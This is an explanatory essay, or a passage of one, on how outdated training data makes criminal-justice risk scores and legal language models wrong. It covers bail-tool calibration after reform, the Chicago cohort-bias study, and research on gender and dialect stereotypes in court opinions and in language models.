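Reminders have the best evidence for reducing missed court dates. In *Reducing Courts' Failure-to-Appear Rate by Written Reminders*, Bornstein, Tomkins and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned thousands of people charged with misdemeanours in Nebraska to receive a postcard or nothing. Of those who received nothing, 12.6% missed court, compared with 8.3% of those who received the most effective postcard, which warned of the penalties for not coming. In *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that a clearer summons form cut missed appearances in New York City by 13% and text messages cut them by 21%. Both studies dealt with minor charges, so the effect may differ for people facing felonies.

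The best-known evidence on detention comes from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) compared detained defendants with similar defendants whom the county had released. Over the next 18 months, prosecutors brought about 30% more felony charges and 20% more misdemeanour charges against the detained group. The study also used the timing of bail hearings, which was unrelated to how dangerous defendants were. Defendants with hearings late in the week were more likely to pay bail and go home, probably because relatives could find the money more easily at the weekend.

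The Harris County finding supports the idea that less detention means less crime later, but it is only indirect evidence for zombie predictions. A bail score forecasts what a released person will do before the case ends, and much of the harm in Harris County came after the case ended. The evidence is most relevant to people who spend some days in jail before release. If reform gets them out sooner, they may hold on to a job or flat that keeps them out of trouble.

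There is weaker evidence that setting less cash bail lowers risk. The Colorado commission cited research from Jefferson County that found no worse outcomes when judges relied less on money. That is a good reason to stop demanding money, but if outcomes stayed the same, an old score would be about as accurate as before. Supervision could raise or lower the number of recorded failures, because an officer who helps someone get to court may also notice more violations.

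### The Colorado gap

Koepke and Robinson's clearest numbers come from Colorado. On 11 May 2013 the governor signed the first comprehensive overhaul of the state's bail statutes since 1972. It told courts to presume that defendants were eligible for release under the least restrictive suitable conditions, and it discouraged cash bail. The CPAT's developers had gathered their data earlier. These are the rates they projected for the top risk category and the rates that two counties later recorded:

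| Top CPAT category | Projected | Denver 2013 | Denver 2014 | Mesa County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 49% | 20% | 23% | 15% |
| New offence | 42% | 18% | 20% | 28% |

A Denver judge who relied on the projections would have thought a defendant in the top risk category was more than twice as likely to miss court as they really were. Whatever caused it, this is a serious error for anyone deciding whether to release that defendant.

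The dates make bail reform a poor explanation for the Denver figures, though. Mauro and Erler show that only 7% of felony bonds in Denver in 2013 were releases on a promise to return, up from 5% the year before. The share reached 20% in 2014 and 48% in 2017. So the gap in missed hearings was already at its widest when judges had hardly begun to give up cash bail. Denver's new supervision system is a better candidate, since it started in 2012.

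Reminders alone could not have produced a gap this large. Missed hearings in the top category were 59% below the projection in Denver and 69% below it in Mesa County. The most effective reminder postcard in Nebraska cut missed hearings by about a third, which would lower the projected 49% only to about 32%.

Koepke and Robinson also point out that Denver's defendants scored higher than the developers had expected. About 30% of the people in the original sample fell into the top two categories, compared with 49% in Denver. But Denver's share was already 49% in 2012, before the new law. A reform would not be expected to raise scores anyway, because it changes what people do after release, not the facts that the score counts. More likely, the people whom Denver's staff interviewed simply had longer records or less stable housing than the original mix from ten counties. (The 2014 distribution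 in *Danger Ahead* adds up to 110%. Mauro and Erler's slides give 28% where it prints 38%, which brings the total to 100%.)

### Other reasons for the gap

The projections were probably too extreme from the start. The developers used data on the same people to choose the CPAT's factors, set the points and calculate the failure rates. With only 1,315 cases and a loose statistical threshold, some factors will have looked stronger than they were by chance, and people who had several of them ended up in the top category. Those chance effects don't carry over to a new sample, so people in the top category fail less often than projected and people in the bottom category more often, even if nothing about bail has changed.

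Weld County's figures fit this explanation fairly well. From 2015 to 2017, yearly failure rates in its highest-risk category ranged from 19% to 35%, depending on the measure, compared with projections of 42% and 49%. In the lowest-risk category, missed hearings were if anything more common than the projected 5%. A reform that made everyone more reliable should have lowered the rate in that category too.

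Another possible explanation is selection. Only released people are counted, and they are a safer group when judges detain the most worrying people in a category. The poorest may also stay in jail because they cannot pay bail. The original sample also contained only released people, so selection matters only if the county selected them differently from the courts in that sample.

A broader check makes the case for zombie predictions in Colorado weaker still. Terranova and Ward (2020), in *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project*, tested the CPAT on 3,386 cases from 2015 and 2016 in seven counties, including Denver, Mesa and Weld. They report how many people were in each risk category, which makes it possible to work out what the original projections implied for the whole group:

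| Seven counties, 2015–2016 | Implied by the projections | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 24% | 30% |
| New offence or arrest | 27% | 29% |

After the reform, the old tool slightly underestimated both rates. But the result for missed court depends on the definition. The 30% includes every missed hearing, even if the court did nothing about it. Counting only missed hearings that led to a formal sanction, such as a warrant, gives a rate of 20%, which means the projection was too high. The figures for new offences are not fully comparable either, because Terranova and Ward counted arrests in this part of their study, while the original developers counted new court filings.

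The tool also ranked defendants poorly. Its AUC was 0.54 for missed court and 0.58 for any failure, only slightly better than guessing. If actual failure rates barely differ between the top and bottom categories, the projections will be too high for the top and too low for the bottom, and the county figures seem to fit this pattern. Lowering every prediction, the obvious fix for zombie predictions, would have made the projections for the bottom category even less accurate.

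Terranova and Ward also re-estimated the points for each factor. The weight fell from 10 points to 1 for a past prison sentence and from 13 to 2 for another pending case, while the weight for an active warrant rose from 5 to 9. A man under supervision with a past prison sentence and another pending case would get 28 points for those facts in the original table but only 5 with the new weights. The risk categories would have to change too, but those facts counted for far less in 2015 than the original weights implied. Possible reasons include reform and chance in the small original sample. The new weights did not improve the AUC, and neither did giving every factor one point, much as Burgess had done in 1928.

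As releases without cash bail spread in Denver after 2013, the success rate of supervised people in the top category fell from 58% in 2013 to 45% in 2017, and in category 2 it fell from 81% to 72%. These declines are hard to reconcile with a simple fall in risk. Judges may have been releasing riskier people with the same scores, or stricter supervision may have given people more rules to break. Either explanation is plausible, because the average number of people under supervision each day rose from 953 in 2012 to 2,375 in 2017.

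### The Public Safety Assessment after reform

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, launched the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2012 after researchers had analyzed about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions. The PSA gives each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for missing court and another for new criminal activity, and it flags some defendants as a risk for violence. Koepke and Robinson found smaller gaps for the PSA than for the CPAT, but later results are much less consistent.

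In 2017, the chief judge of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, ordered courts to impose the least restrictive conditions necessary and to avoid cash bail where possible. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* compared the county's outcomes through 2018 with the figures in the PSA's training materials, and also collected results from Kentucky and New Jersey. The newest comparison, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), examined 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico, where voters restricted cash bail in 2016.

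| Place | Group and outcome | Original PSA data | Recorded later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook County | Top score, new offence | 55% | 24% |
| Cook County | Violence flag, violent offence | 7% | about 1% |
| Kentucky | Violence flag, violent offence | 7% | 3% |
| New Jersey | Highest risk, violent offence | 7% | 14% |
| New Mexico | Top score, missed court | 40% | 51.5% |
| New Mexico | Top score, new offence | 55% | about 40% |

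The gap in Cook County is even larger than in Colorado and fits the pattern of a zombie prediction, but old data may not explain all of it. The county was not in the data that produced the PSA, and nobody has published the same comparison for the years before the order. More than half of the county's "high risk" defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended. The Appeal also compares arrests in the original data with charges in Cook County, and some arrests never lead to a charge. The court published its figures in May 2019, so people released in December 2018 had at most five months to offend.

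In New Jersey, by contrast, which ended almost all cash bail in 2017, people in the highest risk category were arrested for violence twice as often as the original data implied for people with the violence flag. Officials there pointed to the state's release rate as an explanation. It was 96%, compared with 84% in Cook County and 69% in Kentucky, and a state that releases nearly everyone also releases people whom other courts would have kept in jail. This can't be the whole explanation, since Cook County released a larger share of people than Kentucky and still recorded less violence among those with the flag.

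In New Mexico, the PSA's original figures were too low for missed hearings and too high for new offences. The state uses the PSA only for felonies, while most places also use it for misdemeanours, so a different mix of cases could explain part of the difference. Severson and colleagues also had to leave out most of the state because its jail records were unreliable. Still, New Mexico's courts would be wrong to assume that, after years of reform, the old tool exaggerates the chance of a missed hearing.

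Two earlier studies from Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, found that the PSA ranked people about as well in data up to 2023 as in data up to 2020, although failure rates had changed in between. The AUC measures only this ranking, so a court that checked nothing else would have missed the change.

These results are good evidence that a tool's original percentages can be badly wrong in a new place or period, but weak evidence that reform is the usual cause or that the errors usually overstate risk. A convincing test would follow the same score in the same county before and after a reform, with a similar share of people released both times.

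### What the old bail system leaves behind

Zombie predictions have more to do with changed circumstances and policy than with a discarded prejudice. Many supporters of bail reform did think it unjust to jail people for being poor. But the CPAT does not give points for failing to pay bail, and its errors in Colorado do not follow from that old practice in any simple way.

When judges set cash bail, release depended partly on money, and in Jefferson County bonds as low as $50 kept some people in jail. The CPAT's sample left such people out. Nobody knows how they would have behaved if released, so the CPAT could overstate or understate the risk for the poorest defendants.

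The CPAT also counts signs of poverty directly. Someone with no phone who rents a home and does not contribute to the rent gets 18 points, enough for category 2 without a criminal record. Newer data would not have removed those points, because the same three facts earned 20 in the 2015–2016 cases. They still predicted failure after the reform, perhaps because people without a phone or a steady home are harder to reach. In a county that sends reminders by text, lacking a phone could become a better predictor than before. The revised tool drops all three items but adds points for being neither employed nor in education.

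The Intercept reported the case of Demontez Campbell, a poor defendant in Kentucky who worked at a Subway and paid child support. He was arrested for burglary and rated a moderate risk, and the judge set bail at $15,000. Campbell spent six months in jail and then pleaded guilty, partly because he did not know how much longer he would have to wait. The Intercept attributes the rating partly to his having no official local address, but the PSA, which Kentucky had adopted by then, has no item for address. The address may have influenced the judge instead. Either way, Kentucky had kept cash bail when it added a risk score.

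New York City's pretrial agency has already replaced its old tool with one built on newer cases, and recent local data like this would be enough if reforms were the only problem. The Pretrial Justice Institute had helped to develop the CPAT, but its paper *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues that no such tool can predict deliberate flight or violence well enough to justify taking away a person's liberty. In Washington, DC, where courts release 88% of defendants, only 1% of those released are arrested for a violent crime before trial. A tool fitted to last year's cases would still face the difficulty of identifying that 1%.

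## Risk scores applied to people born later

Comparing bail scores across counties makes it hard to separate the effect of the data's age from differences in place, caseload and release rates. A study of Chicago children, *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023), avoids most of these complications. Models trained on people born between 1979 and 1988 predicted far too many arrests among people from the same city born in the mid-1990s. The researchers called this error cohort bias, a cohort being a group of people born in the same period.

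### Two generations from one city

The children came from the Project on Human Development in Chicago Neighborhoods. In the mid-1990s its staff screened about 35,000 households in a representative sample of neighbourhoods and enrolled more than 6,200 children, from newborns to 18-year-olds. Montana and colleagues used the 1,057 whom staff interviewed again between 2011 and 2013. The older group were 9, 12 or 15 when the project began, and the younger group were babies. State records showed whether police in Illinois had arrested each person between the ages of 17 and 24. The older group were those ages from about 1996 to 2012, and the younger group from about 2011 to 2020.

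*Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021) had already found a large gap in arrests between these two groups. From age 17 to 24, police arrested members of the older group 1.16 times on average, against 0.61 times for the younger group. Childhood circumstances did not account for the gap. In a model that adjusted for sex, race, immigrant background, self-control and family welfare receipt, being born later raised a person's chance of belonging to the group whom police rarely or never arrested by 16 percentage points. Growing up in a family that did not receive welfare raised that chance by 7 points, and moving from one standard deviation below average self-control to one above raised it by 13.

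Montana and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the older group. Logistic regression is the usual method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Lasso and ridge regression are variants that shrink the weights so that the model learns fewer chance patterns, and random forests combine the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers ran each model with two sets of predictors. The smaller set had sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family welfare receipt, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. The larger set had 35 predictors, including household income, aggression, and poverty and violent crime in the neighbourhood. No court used these research models, but they ranked people at least as well as tools in actual use do.

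### How far off the predictions were

To test calibration, the researchers compared each person's predicted probability of arrest, *p*, with the outcome, *y*, which is 1 if police arrested the person and 0 if they did not. They fitted a straight line through zero, whose slope is

*b* = Σ*py* / Σ*p*²

If a model gives ten people a 40% chance each and police arrest two of them, the slope is (0.4 × 2) / (10 × 0.16) = 0.5, which is the observed 20% divided by the predicted 40%. A slope of 1 means predictions match arrests on average, and a slope below 1 means they are too high. When predictions vary, the higher ones count for more, so the slope mostly reflects how well predictions match arrests among people the model rates as risky.

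| Slope for models trained on the older group | Logistic regression, smaller set | Lasso, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Older group | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Younger group | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Younger group, White and other | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Younger group, Black | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Younger group, Latino | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Younger group, with arrest at 17–18 as an extra predictor | 0.60 | 0.74 |

For the younger group as a whole, the logistic model's predictions were 89% too high (1/0.53, or 1.89, times the observed rate). The lasso model's were 56% too high, and ridge regression and random forests gave similar results. With the 30% detention threshold from the earlier bail example, the logistic model would on average be too harsh on people with predictions between 30% and about 57%, rather than between 30% and 40%.

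Fitting chance patterns in a small sample is a likely cause of Colorado's extreme bail projections, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the overprediction in Chicago. Lasso, ridge and random forests all guard against this problem, and they overpredicted too.

Real risk scores rely heavily on criminal history, which might correct some of the error because past arrests provide information about a person's own risk. The last row of the table shows the results of adding arrest at age 17 or 18 as a predictor of arrest from 19 to 24. This reduced the error, but the predictions were still 67% too high for the logistic model and 35% too high for lasso. The researchers also tried predicting arrest from 22 to 24 based on arrests from 17 to 21, and tried a version that used arrests from 10 to 16. Both gave similar results, as did looking only at people with very low self-control or only at the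 quarter whom the models rated riskiest.

### The error in each racial group

The old models overpredicted in every racial group, so cohort bias is distinct from racial bias. The proportional error was smallest for Black participants. The logistic model's predictions were 67% too high for them, 104% for Latinos, and 122% for the remaining group, most of whom were white. The lasso model's errors followed the same order. The differences between groups may be partly due to chance, since the remaining group included only 242 people across both generations.

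If the error had come mostly from drug arrests that police concentrated in Black neighbourhoods, it should have been largest for Black participants, as it was for group A in the earlier invented example. But Neil and colleagues did not find that the gap between generations differed significantly by race.

In an essay for Vital City, Robert Sampson, who co-wrote the study, writes that arrests fell most for the most disadvantaged, particularly poor Black youth. Both findings can be true, because a large drop from a high rate may be proportionally modest. For example, a drop from 60% to 36% is 24 percentage points and leaves the old prediction 67% too high, while a drop from 30% to 14% is only 16 points but leaves the old prediction 114% too high. Measured in percentage points, an outdated score could still harm Black defendants most.

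Newer data would not close the racial gap in arrests either. In *The Social Foundations of Racial Inequalities in Arrest Over the Life Course*, Sampson and Neil (2024) found large Black–White disparities among participants in the same project and traced them to unequal childhood conditions, which had similar effects in different periods.

### More than the base rate moved

If arrests had simply become rarer for everyone, a developer could lower all the predictions and keep the ranking. Montana and colleagues checked whether this would be enough by training a second logistic model on the younger group and comparing the weights. In such a model, the probability of arrest is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* is a constant, called the intercept, plus each predictor multiplied by its weight. These are some of the results:

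| | Older group | Younger group | *P*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.770 | −1.696 | below 0.001 |
| Male | 0.651 | 0.615 | 0.84 |
| Low self-control | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.88 |
| Latino | 0.427 | −0.061 | 0.08 |
| Family received welfare | 0.209 | −0.112 | 0.07 |
| Single caregiver | 0.162 | 0.675 | 0.007 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.498 | 0.453 | 0.001 |

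The intercepts give a 31.6% chance of arrest in the older group and 15.5% in the younger group when every other term is zero. The standard errors are similar for very different predictors, which suggests that the researchers put them all on a common scale. If so, these percentages describe someone who is average on every predictor.

The intercept accounts for much of the error, but some of the weights changed too. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group and a higher risk in the younger group. A developer who corrected only the intercept would still lower the risk scores of immigrants' children, although the newer data support raising them. This doesn't show that immigrants' children became more troublesome because, as Montana and colleagues note, which weights shift depends on what else is in the model. The evidence is firmer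 that several weights shifted by more than chance would readily explain.

Because the weights changed, the two generations' models also differ in whom they rank as most at risk. The researchers ranked the younger group twice, once with a model trained on the older group and once with a model trained on the younger group. Across eight such comparisons, on average only 53% of the people in one model's top quarter were also in the other's, with a range of 44% to 64%. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by 25%.

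Part of this disagreement is probably noise. The younger group was smaller, and a model trained on few people picks up chance patterns. The lowest overlap came from ordinary logistic regression with all 35 predictors, the combination most prone to this problem. For comparison, the researchers ranked the older group with different methods and found overlaps of 65% to 98%. But those models had all learned from the same people, so they shared the same chance patterns and should agree more. The evidence that the old models overstated risk is therefore stronger than the evidence that they picked out the wrong people.

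The AUCs support the same conclusion. When the researchers applied the old models to the younger group instead of the older one, the AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.669 with the smaller set of predictors, but only from 0.730 to 0.712 with the larger set. The model with the larger set still ranked people nearly as well as before, although its predictions were 56% too high.

Adding neighbourhood conditions to the models did not reduce the error. The researchers included the poverty rate, racial composition, home ownership and share of homes with children in each person's neighbourhood at ages 9, 13 and 17.

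According to a summary of Sampson's 2026 book *Marked by Time*, which develops these results, people with high self-control in the 1980s generation had the same arrest rate at 20 as people with low self-control in the 1990s generation. Sampson interprets this as a change in what self-control means for outcomes such as arrest. The table above suggests a simpler reading, that the chance of arrest fell for everyone. The weight on low self-control barely changed, so it separated people about equally well within each generation. A score that turns low self-control into a fixed probability of arrest would still be badly wrong.

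### Drug arrests, disorder arrests and behaviour

The older group grew up during the war on drugs, so the researchers repeated the analysis without drug arrests to test whether drug enforcement explained the error. The results were nearly identical. This is good evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, in which old models overpredict because they learned from drug arrests that police no longer make.

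Removing drug arrests is a narrow test, however, because it changes the outcome only for people with no other arrests. The models predict whether police arrested someone at all, so a person with one arrest for possession and another for theft still counts as arrested when the possession arrest is left out.

Drug enforcement looks much more important when arrests are counted. Neil and colleagues identified a small group, about 4.5% of the sample, whom police arrested repeatedly. Between ages 17 and 24, members of this group born in the 1980s averaged 3.66 drug arrests each, compared with 1.27 for those born in the 1990s. The two cohorts hardly differed in arrests for violence and property crime. The extra drug arrests can raise scores that count earlier arrests, such as Georgia's parole score. If all of them were felonies, they would add about 0.22 to a man's score there, roughly as much as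 being four and a half years younger.

Other kinds of policing changed as well. In the Harvard Gazette interview *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026), Sampson said that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 70% between 1995 and 2021 while drug use stayed flat, and that arrests for public disorder fell by more than 90%. The Vital City essay puts the fall in drug arrests at 90%. Leaving drug arrests out of the data would still leave in disorder arrests, which may have been some young people's only contact with the police.

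Behaviour changed too. According to the same interview, members of the older groups were twice as likely to use a gun. Sampson attributes the fall in crime to several causes, including less lead in children's blood and more active community organisations. According to Montana and colleagues, an earlier analysis of the same data, Neil and Sampson's *The Birth Lottery of History* (2021), attributed about half of the gap in arrests to behaviour and half to enforcement. If that split held for the average person in the logistic model, each would account for about 8 of the 16 percentage points by which the chance of arrest fell.

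Only the part of the error due to changes in enforcement could be legacy bias. A model that overstates risk because young people now carry fewer guns is out of date, but it doesn't reflect a value that people have since discarded. Even the enforcement part fits the definition loosely. Chicago's drug arrests fell over two decades, with no single changeover date, and police can make fewer arrests because budgets or priorities change, not only because they or the public have come to think the arrests wrong. The Chicago study is the best measurement of how much an old model can overpredict, but it is much weaker evidence of how much of that error comes from discarded values.

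### How far the result carries

The participants were a cross-section of Chicago's children, and most had few or no arrests. Bail and parole scores are applied to people whom police have already arrested, and the error could be smaller for them. When police make fewer arrests, the remaining arrests may involve more serious cases, so a defendant in 2020 could be riskier than one with the same record in 2000. Consistent with this, adding earlier arrests reduced the error in Chicago. Montana and colleagues call for the same test on people already in the justice system.

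The sample also lost people over the years, which Sampson (2025) names as a limitation in *Augmenting, Analyzing, and Archiving Criminal Trajectories in Four Birth Cohorts*, a final report to the US Justice Department. The project did use weights to keep the sample representative.

When researchers compare two groups at the same ages, the group born later is always observed later. The study therefore cannot tell whether the younger group had fewer arrests because of how they grew up or because police in the 2010s were arresting fewer people of every age. If policing changed for everyone, a score built on data from 2000 will also be too high for a 45-year-old defendant today, although the term "cohort bias" might suggest that only people born later are affected.

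An old model can also underpredict if it was trained when arrests were low and they then rose. The major types of arrest in Chicago fell by at least two-thirds from the 1990s, but many of these trends later levelled off or reversed. Conditions also changed quickly for the younger group, who had grown up with less violence than the older group. Gun homicides jumped in 2016 and again in 2021, and by their mid-20s the group's members were victims of gun violence about as often as people born in the 1980s had been. In February 2026, Sampson told the Harvard Gazette about record falls in murder during the previous year.

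### Whether judges make the same mistake

Montana and colleagues do not argue for scrapping risk scores. Without a score, the decision falls to a judge, who may also rely on an outdated idea of who gets into trouble. A judge who spent the 1990s sentencing young men in Chicago may have learned to see a poor teenager from a single-parent home as a likely offender, and nobody corrects that view the way a score can be recalibrated. The researchers leave open how well judges, prosecutors and police notice that the world has changed.

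The economist Ashesh Rambachan has estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct, Courthouse News reported. The estimate concerns how judges use defendants' characteristics, but it does not show whether their beliefs lag behind falling crime.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, from Cornell and the University of Chicago, published a companion piece to the cohort study (2023) in the same journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Ludwig's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists the piece as a comment on the study. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier article on the justice system by Ludwig and Mullainathan, "Fragile algorithms and fallible decision-makers".

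Risk scores have one advantage over judges, because anyone with the data can measure a score's error and refit it. But agencies may wait a long time to do so. New York City's pretrial agency did not update its 2003 tool until 2020. Montana and colleagues recommend frequent updates and suggest giving recent cases more weight. In the Vital City conversation *Does When We're Born Make Us Who We Are?*, Sampson credited New York with being at the forefront of updating its tools.

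Sampson's larger worry is that courts and employers treat an arrest record as evidence of a person's character when it also depends on when the person was young. The Vital City essay describes a "character trap", in which someone is denied bail, a job or a flat because of an inflated prediction, which then makes further arrests more likely. Some evidence from the Chicago project supports one part of this. Sampson's report to the Justice Department says that people arrested as minors were 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to graduate from a four-year college, and that the gap remained among those who had enrolled. But that result concerns the arrest itself, and the harm from an inflated risk score would have to be measured separately.

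## Stereotypes in old judgments and the models trained on them

Judges also express their beliefs in their written opinions. An opinion from 1950 that treats a wife as a dependant stays in the law reports, and developers now train models on millions of opinions, including old ones like this. An outdated stereotype can affect a prediction this way only if the old opinions contain it, a model trained on them represents it, and the model's output depends on it.

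There is good evidence for the first and decent evidence for the second, though the latter comes mostly from general text. On the third, recent tests show that changing a party's sex or background can change the predicted outcome, but none shows that the age of the training text is the cause.

### How words pick up associations

Text classifiers and language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. In a common method, an algorithm processes a large collection of text and adjusts the lists until words with similar neighbours have similar numbers. "France" then ends up close to "Austria" and "Italy", even though nobody has labelled them as countries. In the same way, if judges mostly write about men at work and women at home, "he" ends up nearer to "salary" and "she" nearer to "children".

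Researchers measure this with an association test. They usually take the closeness of two embeddings *a* and *b* to be the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The gender association of a word *w* is then

*s*(*w*) = cos(*w*, *m*) − cos(*w*, *f*)

where *m* is the average embedding of male words such as "he" and "man", and *f* is the average for female words.

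Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let *m* = (1, 0), *f* = (0, 1), "office" = (0.8, 0.6) and "husband" = (0.6, 0.8). All four have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. "Office" scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and leans male. "Husband" scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and leans female, which happens if judges mostly use the word in sentences about a man's wife.

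Suppose a developer uses these embeddings to predict whether claims for lost earnings succeed. The classifier multiplies each word's numbers by learned weights and adds the results. If successful claims often mention an office, the weights may end up near (0.8, 0.6). "He" then adds 0.8 to the score and "she" only 0.6, so a woman's claim looks weaker even if no woman in the training cases lost. But if the weights were (0.7, 0.7), both pronouns would add 0.7, and the stereotype in the embeddings would not affect the score.

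Newer language models compute a fresh embedding for each word from the text around it, so researchers test them with whole sentences.

### What a century of opinions contains

*Sexism in the Judiciary* (Baker Gillis, 2021) is the largest test for stereotypes in judgments, covering 6.7 million US state court decisions from the Caselaw Access Project, a collection that Harvard Law School released in 2018. Baker Gillis first used word lists from earlier research, but the result was fragile. Employment words leaned towards men by 0.03, well within the normal spread of about 0.07 for common words, and testing only some of the words reversed the direction.

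Baker Gillis then took the words from the opinions themselves. An algorithm used pronouns and first names to sort sentences into those about men and those about women, then picked the 250 words most typical of each. Leaving aside pronouns and legal terms, "office" was the most male word and "husband" the most female. Using lists drawn from these words, employment leaned towards men by 0.19 and family towards women by 0.22, roughly two and a half to three times the normal spread. When a second algorithm grouped the words, one female-leaning group included "unchaste", "lewd" and "seduced", and another included "feeble", "weak" and "incapable".

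This is partly circular, because words picked from sentences about men will tend to lean male in embeddings trained on the same sentences. Baker Gillis also repeated the procedure for every five-year period from 1920 to 2017, and the comparison over time is more informative. Employment words leaned male in every period before 1980, then hovered around zero with a slight lean towards women. The lean in family words shrank steadily from 1920. But "husband" was the top word for women in every period, and no family word appeared on the men's list until "wife" in 2005. The first work-related word on the women's list was "housework", in 1950.

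This study compares eras and finds stronger associations in the older opinions. It is less clear whether those associations reflect an attitude. Both trends closely follow women's growing share of the workforce (R² of about 0.87), although any two series that move steadily for a century will fit each other well. If few women had jobs in 1920, few could come to court as injured workers, and even a fair-minded judge would have written mostly about men at work. That part of the trend would come from changes in women's employment rather than in values.

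Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, give some reason to think that embeddings contain more than such facts. They compared each occupation's gender association in embeddings of present-day news text with the share of its workers who are women and with people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female it is. The ratings matched the embeddings better (*r*² of 0.66 against 0.41), and in a regression that included both, only the ratings remained significant.

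They also compared eras, using a separate embedding for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. In 1910 the adjectives most associated with women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate". By 1990 they included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional". The sharpest change came in the 1960s and 1970s, during the women's movement. The embeddings were based on books and other general American English, so the result is only indirect evidence about judges.

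In "Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary" (2024), Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Arianna Ornaghi applied an association test to the opinions of US circuit judges. According to Baker Gillis, opinions by female and younger judges tended to show less gender bias than those by older men. Because this compares judges rather than eras, the gap between older and younger judges could mean that biased attitudes were fading, but it would also appear if judges of every generation wrote more traditionally as they aged.

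### The collections and their age

Developers have built other resources on the Caselaw Access Project, which spans three centuries. One is *CLERC* (2024), a dataset for training systems that find relevant cases and draft legal analysis. *CLERC* warns that past case law may contain racism and sexism, and that systems built on it could spread them.

*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass et al., 2022) describes a collection of about 256 gigabytes of text from 35 sources, including court opinions, statutes, contracts and agency decisions. The paper's ethics statement acknowledges that some of the opinions may rely on precedents from "past legal regimes including racial or other discrimination". The researchers kept these opinions, partly because a legal model has to understand civil rights cases such as *Brown v. Board of Education*, which outlawed school segregation, and *Loving v. Virginia*, which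 struck down bans on interracial marriage. The Supreme Court decisions they analyzed also include *Dred Scott* (1857), which held that Black Americans descended from slaves were not citizens.

*Loving* quotes the statute it strikes down, so the words of the old norm also appear in the opinion that abolished it. A simple embedding counts those words the same way whether the judge is applying the statute or rejecting it. Offensive vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to which opinions express an outdated view. Henderson and colleagues expect epithets in the collection to be mostly quotations or historical material, since professional rules now forbid judges and lawyers from using them. The researchers could not measure how common subtler stereotyping is.

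The Cambridge Law Corpus, which Östling, Sargeant and colleagues published in 2023, is much more recent on the whole. It has more than 250,000 UK cases, most of them from this century, although the oldest date from the 16th. *Bias in Legal Data for Generative AI*, by Sargeant and Magnusson, two of the corpus's compilers, surveys the types of bias in such data, their sources and their possible effects. It argues that the ethical and legal implications of using case law to build generative tools need more critical scrutiny. The survey does not separate old attitudes from current ones.

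*Identifying biases in legal data* (Sargent and Weber, 2021), an earlier, similarly named paper by different researchers, distinguishes two problems that any of these collections could have. The first is representation bias, where a group appears too often or too rarely, and the second is sentencing disparities, where courts treat similar cases differently depending on the group. Both can exist in recent judgments as well as old ones.

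### A 1933 stereotype in a modern model

The most direct evidence that a model can represent an old attitude comes from general language models. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve versions of models up to GPT-4, all since superseded. Without mentioning race, the researchers gave each model short texts in African American English or in standard American English, often with the same meaning, and asked what the writer was like. They compared the models' adjectives with stereotypes about African Americans recorded in 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012.

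The adjectives the models chose for writers of African American English agreed best with the 1933 survey and less with each later one, falling close to chance for 2012. GPT-4's top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, GPT-4's top five were all positive, and the answers across the models were closest to the 2012 survey. Training on human feedback seems to have made the later models less negative about a named group without removing the association with the dialect.

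This study compares eras, but the match with 1933 does not prove that the models learned the stereotype from old text. Surveys record only what people are willing to say. Many Americans may still have a low opinion of people who speak this way but have learned not to say so. A model could then pick up the same opinion from recent text. Hofmann and colleagues lean towards this explanation, since they link their result to inconsistent racial attitudes in the United States today.

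The association also affected decisions. In hypothetical cases, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English, and more likely to choose the death penalty for those who had committed murder.

Results for newer models are mixed. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested three small models and found little overall difference by dialect in the jobs they assigned to writers. But Claude Haiku assigned speakers of African American English the job of janitor 14 times and software engineer once, compared with 8 and 7 times for speakers of standard English. The other two models, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini, labeled speakers of African American English as trustworthy less often. With so few answers, some of these differences could be due to chance.

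### Bail in Uttar Pradesh and appeals in Switzerland

Two older studies looked for the same kind of association in models trained on court documents. *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues, 2023) used 10,000 Hindi bail cases from Uttar Pradesh. An algorithm grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, and the researchers reduced each case to five topic keywords and two offence categories. They then trained a decision tree, a model that works through a series of simple questions, to predict whether the court would grant bail.

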